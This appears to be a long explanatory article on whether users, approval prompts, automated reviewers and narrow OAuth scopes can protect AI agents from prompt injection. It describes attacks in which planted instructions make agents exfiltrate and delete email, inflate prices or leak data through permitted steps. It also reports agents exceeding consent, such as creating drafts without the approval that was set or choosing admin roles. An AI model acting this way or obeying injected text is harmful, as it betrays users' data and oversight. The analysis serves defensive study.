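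Each participant completed three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email, producing a medical report and comparing transport prices. The researchers had sabotaged the agent in all nine. Five tasks used instructions planted in material the agent read, such as a CV or a web page. In the email task, a hostile message led the agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker, and delete both the request and the reply. In the transport task, the attack was in a tool's description, so there was no suspicious sender to notice. It made the agent add ten dollars to a competitor's fare. Another task involved no hostile message. The agent booked a doctor's appointment and then a flight, and carried information about the user's recent heart surgery over into the flight booking.

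The participants didn't know the study was about security. After the tasks, Li and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted an answer of "Yes" or "Unsure" as perceiving the risk. To count as correctly identifying the attack, a participant also had to describe how it worked. Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% perceived the risk and 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

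Someone who thought a cover letter read oddly could count towards the 8.6% without suspecting that a web page had steered the agent. Such vague suspicion might still be enough to prevent harm if it came early and the user stopped the task. Correct identification is much stronger evidence that the participant noticed the attack itself. Neither the suspicion rate nor the identification rate shows how many people would have stopped the agent in time.

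Li and colleagues present 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. They count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, while their rates across all groups average 14.1%. Both numbers can be right if the 14.1% is calculated by treating each person's three tasks separately. If so, more than a quarter of the participants noticed something at least once, but the participants overall still missed the great majority of attacks.

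#### Warnings and expertise

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three warnings. The table shows how often participants reported noticing something under each.

| Warning | All participants | IT professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that halts the work when output looks suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

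Only 24% of the people given the opening notice remembered seeing it. The interrupting alert worked best, raising correct identification to 17.2%, but its value depended heavily on how easily people could check the agent's work. An odd spelling is visible in a letter, for example, but a reply that the agent has sent and deleted is not. With the alert, detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

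HAT-Lab's alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product with such an alert would first need software that could recognise the attack. The result is weak evidence about approval prompts, which also appear for harmless actions.

Li and colleagues emphasize the poor performance of IT professionals, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and take for granted the process that produced it. When the agent recommended a malicious software package in one task, none of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. But the overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, and Li and colleagues give no significance test for them, so it is safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't help.

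Participants who said they regularly checked AI output weren't noticeably better at spotting attacks either. Before the experiment, 75.9% of participants said that they often checked AI output. Those who reported checking often or always noticed 8.26% of the attacks, compared with 8.22% for those who reported checking less. People who distrusted the agent's output during a task noticed 23.19%, compared with 7.02% for those who didn't. But they rated their trust in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, so some of them probably lost trust because they had spotted the problem.

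#### How far to trust the numbers

The study's biggest weakness is that Li and colleagues report no comparison group with an honest agent. Some people will call an ordinary cover letter "questionable", and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much of the 8.6% was real detection. The stronger warnings may also have made people more likely to answer "Unsure". Correct identification is less affected by this problem, and it also rose with the alert.

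The group sizes are also unclear. The method description gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings, but the results tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, each single-task result for the alert comes from about 20 people, and the difference between 15% and 40% is five people.

Participants in the study may have been less careful than they would be at home, because they were handling invented data for a fixed fee and mistakes had no consequences for them. But they had only three short tasks to concentrate on, whereas people at work may leave an agent running for hours. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the planted attacks worked on it in 98.9% of trial runs. Newer models may resist more of them. The experiment therefore shows how people respond once an agent has gone wrong, but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

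### What two phishing trials found

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, or giving away a password. Employers have tried for years to train staff to recognise them, and two large randomised trials tested whether this training works.

Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training whenever they clicked a link in a simulated email, and the fifth saw only an error page. Employees received the emails in different orders, so that a month of easier-to-spot emails would not be mistaken for an improvement.

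Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. In the statistical model, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The effect was probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference on the vacation email, which 31.0% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups.

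Employees ended over half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Among those who received interactive lessons, people who had finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking later. Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, although they found no such benefit among people who finished the static pages. They also found no significant link between how recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

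The earlier trial was even less encouraging about training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. The company randomly varied whether emails carried a warning, whether employees who fell for a simulated email were sent to a training page, and whether employees got feedback when they reported a suspicious message.

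Employees in the training groups clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 in the equally large groups without training. They also went on to take a dangerous action, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). One possible reason is that the training falsely reassured them. In a follow-up survey, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Li and colleagues saw something similar in HAT-Lab, where people who missed the attack often trusted AI more after seeing the stronger warnings. Lain and colleagues tested only training that employees could skip, so their result doesn't show that all training backfires.

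Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for a short warning and 1,289 for a detailed one, a reduction of about two-thirds. This is the best evidence that people can act on a well-placed cue. But the test was favourable, because the company put these warnings on every simulated phishing email and on no legitimate ones. A real filter misses some phishing emails and flags some legitimate ones, and people learn to ignore a warning that is often wrong.

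### What carries over to agents

Both trials show that a low failure rate on any one message gives little protection over time. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven of the emails and fell for the last one. In Lain and colleagues' trial, 32.1% clicked at least once. An agent's user faces the same problem, because an attacker can keep trying and only needs to succeed once.

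The large differences between emails should also carry over, so average performance overstates how well people will do against an attacker who reuses the most effective wording. People's priorities are probably similar too. Ho and colleagues attribute the neglected training partly to computer users treating security as a secondary goal, and a HAT-Lab participant said they missed the alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

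The phishing click rates themselves do not apply to prompt injection. A phishing email works only if the recipient acts on it, so they always have a chance to refuse. With prompt injection, the model reads the text and takes the action, and how often it fails depends on the model and its defences. The human check matters only if the model fails, and then only if the user can see what is happening. Much of what phishing training teaches, such as comparing a sender's name with the address, also does little against instructions hidden in white text in a genuine applicant's CV.

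Li and colleagues argue that people are less alert to threats when using an agent than when reading email. An unexpected message may make someone ask whether it is safe, but a person who has delegated a task mainly wants to know whether it is finished. The idea is plausible, but their study had no group doing the same tasks without an agent. Their 8.6% also shouldn't be compared with the about 90% of employees who didn't click on a typical phishing email, because many of those employees may have been too busy to open it.

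### Two illustrations

Two calculations with invented figures show what vigilance would have to achieve. In the first, a user catches each hostile item with probability 0.95, far better than anyone managed in HAT-Lab. Assume that each catch is independent of the others. The chance of catching all 20 of 20 hostile items is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

The user therefore has about a 64% chance of missing at least one item. To reduce that to 5%, they would need about a 99.7% chance of catching each item.

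A user's mistakes aren't independent. Someone who doesn't know about hidden text will miss every attack that uses it and may catch all the others. This makes a user more likely to catch every attack than the formula suggests, but an attacker who discovers what the user misses has a method that works every time.

Checking also takes time. Suppose one item in 10,000 is hostile, and the user checks 100 items a day for 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. On average, one hostile item turns up every 100 days, after about 83 hours of checking, or roughly two working weeks. That effort might be worthwhile if it reliably prevented a serious theft, but 30 seconds is not long enough to find text in an invisible layer of a PDF.

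False alarms make the work more discouraging. If the same user wrongly suspects 1% of harmless items, they will raise about 100 false alarms for each hostile item. After three months of nothing but false alarms, few people would still be looking carefully. One HAT-Lab participant, a teacher, used to believe in double-checking AI but relaxed after finding that the agent did "just fine".

### Where alert users do help

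Users' attention still has some value. Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can experience an attack safely. Among participants who noticed an attack under either of the stronger warnings, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. However, they said so straight after the experiment, and nobody tested them later. The figure also excludes participants who didn't notice the attack. Practice of this kind may still work better than a page of tips, as the result for completed interactive lessons at UC San Diego Health also suggests.

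The evidence for reporting is stronger. In Lain and colleagues' trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees used it throughout the 15 months with no sign of fatigue. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Overall, 68% of reports were correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to examine. In the last five months, reports of real attacks led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total.

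Reporting can work even when most people miss an attack, because only a few need to notice it. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, probably including one within five minutes. The company could then remove the message from everyone else's inbox. Anthropic asks users who see unexpected behaviour to stop the task and report it, and a vendor could use such reports to improve its filters for all its customers.

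Agents make such reports harder to obtain because their users may see only a summary of an email, whereas the employees in the trial could see the emails they reported. A report also comes too late for anyone whose agent has already sent out private files, and it protects no one else if the attack was written for a single household.

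## Approval prompts and automated reviewers

An approval prompt pauses the agent before it acts, so the user can refuse a harmful action rather than report it afterwards. The user also doesn't have to search a mailbox for hostile text. This makes prompts the most promising form of user vigilance, and desktop agents have relied on them heavily. But users approve nearly all of them. During 2026, Anthropic began moving most of these decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier that checks the agent's actions before they run.

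### What a prompt leaves out

A typical approval prompt names a tool and its target, such as a command to run or a person to email. That is enough for users to catch an action that obviously doesn't match their request. For example, a user who asked the agent to move a meeting will probably notice a prompt to email everyone in the address book.

Commands are harder to judge. A prompt might show only a request to run a file called tidy_photos.py, but the file may contain hundreds of lines of code that the agent wrote a minute earlier, and approving the command approves all of them. To make an informed decision, the user would have to open the file, understand it and check whether it downloads anything else.

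An approval prompt also omits what happened earlier in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file's name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals that the attachment contains the rows the user wanted to withhold. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because each step looks acceptable but together they break the user's rule.

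Sometimes the approval prompt is wrong. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), the security firm Wiz found coding assistants whose approval dialogues named a harmless file when the edit would change a sensitive one.

Users also cannot assume that they will see a prompt whenever their settings call for one. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. They found in the browser's records that the app had marked the action as needing no approval, and Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. A user who chooses "Needs approval" has good reason to expect a prompt, even though creating a draft does little harm and many people would be glad not to be asked.

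### How repetition breeds habit

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the increase doesn't prove that people became less careful.

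Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so someone who read every prompt closely might also approve 97% of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better sign of habit is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down for their quality rather than their safety, so the 39% shows that users were paying attention to the plans but not that they would spot an attack.

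In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied a similar prompt on phones, the screen where Android then listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Browser warnings worked much better. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users, and reported in 2013 that people clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. In Chrome, users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about faulty security certificates, compared with 33.0% in Firefox. The browsers had different users, and Firefox could remember exceptions and so show fewer warnings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that design matters. Malware warnings also have an advantage over an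 agent's prompts, because they appear only after software has found a reason for suspicion.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

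### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic calls its automated reviewer auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One examines what the agent reads, such as a web page or tool output, and adds a warning to the conversation if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The other examines what the agent tries to do and can block it.

In Claude Code, harmless actions such as searching and reading files skip the second check, as do edits in the project folder, which programmers can usually undo. Commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to a classifier. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it would block an action, a slower stage reasons through the case before the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless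 ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4%, but they also let through more of the dangerous actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and withholds the text the agent has read so that injected instructions can't reach the classifier directly. If a web page gets the agent to try to post the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can detect that the user didn't ask for this, even without the page. But it can't always trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier may not be able to distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

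Anthropic also instructs the classifier to evaluate what a command would do, not just how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents. This deals with part of the tidy_photos.py problem, because software can read the whole file every time.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the app goes back to asking the user. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices that illustrates least privilege. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

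Judging the user's consent is much harder. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A similar mistake in a mailbox would be to treat "tidy my inbox" as consent to delete messages permanently.

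### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence that auto mode is safer than prompts is a controlled study it reported in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

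The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

These results raise the question of whether people and software should check actions together. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

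| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A second check is most valuable when it fails in different cases from the first, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 16, but they refused only 6. The most likely explanation is that these commands also looked more innocent to people.

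That calculation applies to people who have to answer every prompt, not to someone who sees only two or three questions a day. The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that the second person would do better. But even early in the sessions, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

#### How much this proves

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that performed best in it. It also benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping, and advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

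The setting was artificial too. The testers worked in an environment the vendor had built for the study, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more alert than usual. HAT-Lab, whose participants also missed most attacks, had the same limitation.

The 89% also depends on which commands were tested. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous but doesn't list them or say how many different ones there were. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier test is reassuring, but it came from different actions and an earlier version of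 the reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode. Cautious people doing risky work may have preferred manual approval, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the mode were no safer. An AI model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data.

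Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. As with human vigilance, this average rate understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own automated reviewer. This is encouraging about the Claude models, but it is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks even without it. The average attack success rate without auto mode was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the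 same three models. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, gave the reviewer a harder test. Its attacks got past auto mode 12% of the time before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterwards. The second test included attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning to the first set. Anthropic notes that the attacks were deliberately malicious and that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

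Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved prompt injection. He particularly worries about a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. The command would match what the user asked for, and the harmful code would be in a package that neither the user nor the reviewer had read. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

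### From programmers to everyone else

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators of Enterprise accounts were to receive an email before the change reached their organisations.

The October change brought automated review to people who use Claude for mail, documents and calendars. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but also that the published data is specifically for Claude Code. A dangerous command is often recognisable, for example because it deletes a whole directory. An email that discloses a client's private plans may look like any other email, and only the user may know that the recipient shouldn't see it. Auto mode may handle such cases well, but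 the 89% figure doesn't measure this.

The change also makes some of Michael and Roesner's criticisms more pressing. They argue that commercial agents tend to make users choose between constant prompts and automated reviewers that they can neither inspect nor control. When they tested Codex in May and June 2026, its automated reviewer had a visible switch and was off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session. Users couldn't leave file searches to the reviewer and approve outgoing mail themselves. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission, with no way to approve any in advance, while its agent mode controlled a remote browser with no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

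Most of the five products let users change their permissions later, but only six of the 21 research proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly do. This option is useful because a user may regret a permission only after seeing how the agent uses it.

### Asking about consequences

If people approve prompts partly because they can't see what is at stake, better prompts should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's stated restrictions. The researchers divided the volunteers among four designs, which gave them progressively more help:

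| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design shows the user's restriction word for word, along with a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The statement links to the earlier steps so the user can check it. The app doesn't tell the user whether to refuse.

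Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. It is less certain whether arranging the information around the consequence also helped. The log and consequence designs contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either design.

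The design also takes half a minute per decision, twice as long as a short prompt, which is too long for an agent that asks fifty times a day. Participants knew they were judging requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. In real use, unsafe requests are rare, and people would probably start to skim the longer screens too.

The same record of earlier steps was much more effective when software acted on it directly. Hossain and colleagues used it to block actions automatically in 120 attacks on one small AI model, and the number that did harm fell from 52 to 6. The model completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without blocking. But when the researchers removed part of the record and the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

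### Letting users write the rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to have users decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving mail, travel and money. Eleven actions were needed for the tasks they had set, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

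One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people with their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 97 of 245 (39.6%), compared with 59.6% for those who decided every time and 53.9% for those with the AI model. After adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the AI group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

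The rules failed mainly because they put off most decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this, since only actions under an "ask" rule led to a prompt.

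Participants' clearest missed opportunity was to block access to private information. The tasks never required the agent to read bank transactions or personal messages, so choosing "never" would not have interfered with them. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known what the agent would need, so keeping the option open must have seemed sensible. But 17 of those 23 said yes when the agent asked to read private messages.

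The AI group's results show a weakness in any automated reviewer that flags suspicious actions but leaves the decision to the user. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. Anthropic's auto mode avoids much of this problem by blocking suspicious actions first and asking the user only when the agent gets stuck.

Not all the actions Yan classed as "excessive" were harmful. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rules group separately, after the main random assignment, although the originally randomized participants showed a similar pattern. Rules about four broad categories may also have been too crude. A rule like "ask before emailing anyone new" would settle more cases than "ask before sending".

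Software would also have to work out which category each tool belongs to. Yan built a program to do this and found that a "never" rule relying on it would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan recommends using the program only to support stricter checks.

Salerno and colleagues' study of practitioners also shows why software shouldn't turn repeated approvals into permanent rules. Someone may click "allow" twenty times because they are tired or have a deadline, and a system that learns from those clicks would wrongly treat them as a preference. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can undo an action.

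They also found that "deny" can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A user who won't let an agent open a password file may be refusing access to that file only, or may not want the agent to use the password at all. An app could offer both choices, but the broader one works only if the app keeps enforcing it after the agent changes its plan.

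### The dispute over "trust this folder"

Some apps grant a great deal of authority through a single prompt. When a programmer opens a project in a coding agent, the app usually asks whether to trust the folder. The folder may contain settings that name helper programs, and answering "yes" can let the agent start those programs with all the user's rights.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) compares the wording of trust prompts in four products, all of which preselected trust. Claude Code's prompt read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with "Yes, I trust this folder" as the default. An earlier version explicitly warned that the project could run code through MCP. It also let users trust the folder with MCP disabled, an option Anthropic has since removed. The prompt in Google's Gemini CLI listed the helper programs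 by name, while the one in GitHub's Copilot CLI didn't mention MCP at all.

The argument resumed in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, the firm Forever Security reported ways for a malicious project to read files elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the user would already have agreed to trust the project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt gives users "zero protection". Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. If the two reports described the same flaw, even Anthropic was unsure where the user's responsibility ended.

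The vendors have a reasonable case. A software project consists largely of programs, and people who open one usually intend to run its code. No app can reliably tell whether a stranger's code is safe, so at some point it has to ask the user. "Zero protection" is an exaggeration, because the prompt may stop someone who has just downloaded a project from an unknown source and hasn't considered the risk.

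But users are answering a question about where the folder came from, and their answer determines what its contents may do. A programmer can truthfully say they trust a colleague's project without meaning that it may read every file on the disk. The question also comes before the agent has done anything, when the user knows least about what trust will involve. The decision would be more informed if the prompt named the helper programs and offered a restricted mode, as Anthropic's earlier dialogue nearly did.

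Anthropic used similar reasoning in July when it told Wiz that the misleading file names were outside its threat model. It argued that the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit, so the decision was theirs. That argument is much less persuasive than the one about trust alone, because nobody can consent to changing one file by approving a change to another. Anthropic had already added a warning to Claude Code in February, describing it as routine hardening. 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* that a researcher claimed in November that Claude Code's VS Code extension still displayed misleading paths, and that Anthropic closed the report as informational.

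### Decisions worth a person's attention

People handle approval prompts best when the prompts are rare and describe consequences they understand. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of everyday actions, refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, who saw commands. About four in five of Yan's participants refused "post publicly that you are travelling" when they decided on every action. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but a description like that is easier to judge than a line of code.

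A plan is a good thing to ask users to approve, because it describes the whole task in ordinary language before the agent changes anything. Users already reject plans often. However, approving a plan protects them from injected text only if the app then prevents the agent from departing from it.

Users should also decide which accounts and folders the agent can reach. These choices come up rarely and affect everything the agent does afterward. Salerno and colleagues found that 58.9% of practitioners would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Many people want a desktop agent for their email, but they can still deny it access to accounts it doesn't need. For anything the agent doesn't need, denying access outright is better than having it ask.

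The agent should stop for actions the user can't take back, such as sending a file to a new recipient, making a payment, publishing something or deleting it permanently. The prompt should show the full address or amount, where any attachment came from, and whether the action can be undone. A tired user may still say yes, so an automated reviewer should check the action as well. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. That advice is consistent with the testers' poor results if "careful" means examining a few important actions at length, but no published experiment has measured how much better people do under those conditions.

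Most other prompts waste the user's attention. Users gain little from approving each search of a folder they have already shared, or each edit they could reverse with one click. Asking someone who can't read code whether a script may run doesn't help either. The app can protect that person more reliably by restricting which files and network addresses the script can reach.

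## Limiting connectors to online accounts

A connector can do only what its token permits in an online account, even if the model follows a stranger's instructions and the user clicks "Allow" without looking. Narrower tokens give more protection, but many connectors request broad ones.

### From consent screen to revocation

Connectors commonly get their tokens through OAuth, an open standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. MCP has adopted it for servers that agents reach over the web. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a new connection goes roughly like this:

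1. The agent's app contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and should name the scopes the app needs, such as "files:read".
2. The app opens the user's browser at an authorization server, which handles sign-in and issues tokens. The app's request names the scopes it wants and the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user signs in and approves or refuses the request on a consent screen. The password goes to the authorization server and never reaches the agent.
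4. After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the app with a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app must also present a secret that it generated before the browser opened, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The app attaches the token to every request. Besides the token's validity and scopes, the MCP server checks that the token was meant for this server.
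6. When the token expires, the server rejects it. The app may also hold a refresh token, which gets it a new access token without another consent screen.
7. The user can end the access early by revoking it, usually in the online service's account settings. Removing the connector from the agent's app may not have the same effect unless the app also notifies the service.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. In practice, the credential is often a key that someone has pasted into a settings file, and it may never expire.

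The first step greatly affects how much access the user grants. If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the app asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the server's developer writes it. If the developer carelessly includes too many scopes, the app gets a broad token before the user has given the agent any task.

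### What scopes can separate

Google and Microsoft both divide access to a mailbox into several scopes, but they draw the lines in different places:

| Task | Gmail scope | Microsoft scope |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Write drafts | gmail.compose, which also permits sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which also permits reading and deleting |
| Send messages | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
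| Delete messages | gmail.modify to move them to the bin, full mailbox access to erase them | Mail.ReadWrite |

Many people would like an assistant that drafts replies and leaves the sending to them, but neither Google nor Microsoft offers outside apps a mailbox scope for drafting alone. A Gmail token that can save a draft can also send it, so the app has to withhold the sending tool from the agent. Microsoft separates drafting from sending, but its drafting scope also lets the agent delete the user's mail.

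The scopes also tend to cover more messages than a task needs. An agent looking for the date of a boiler inspection needs one email thread, but gmail.readonly opens the whole mailbox, including old bank correspondence and any password-reset links that arrive while the agent is working. Google offers finer access for Drive, where the drive.file scope covers only files that the app created or that the user picked for it. Calendar access falls between the two. An agent looking for a free hour can use a scope that shows only when the user is busy, without meeting titles or guests.

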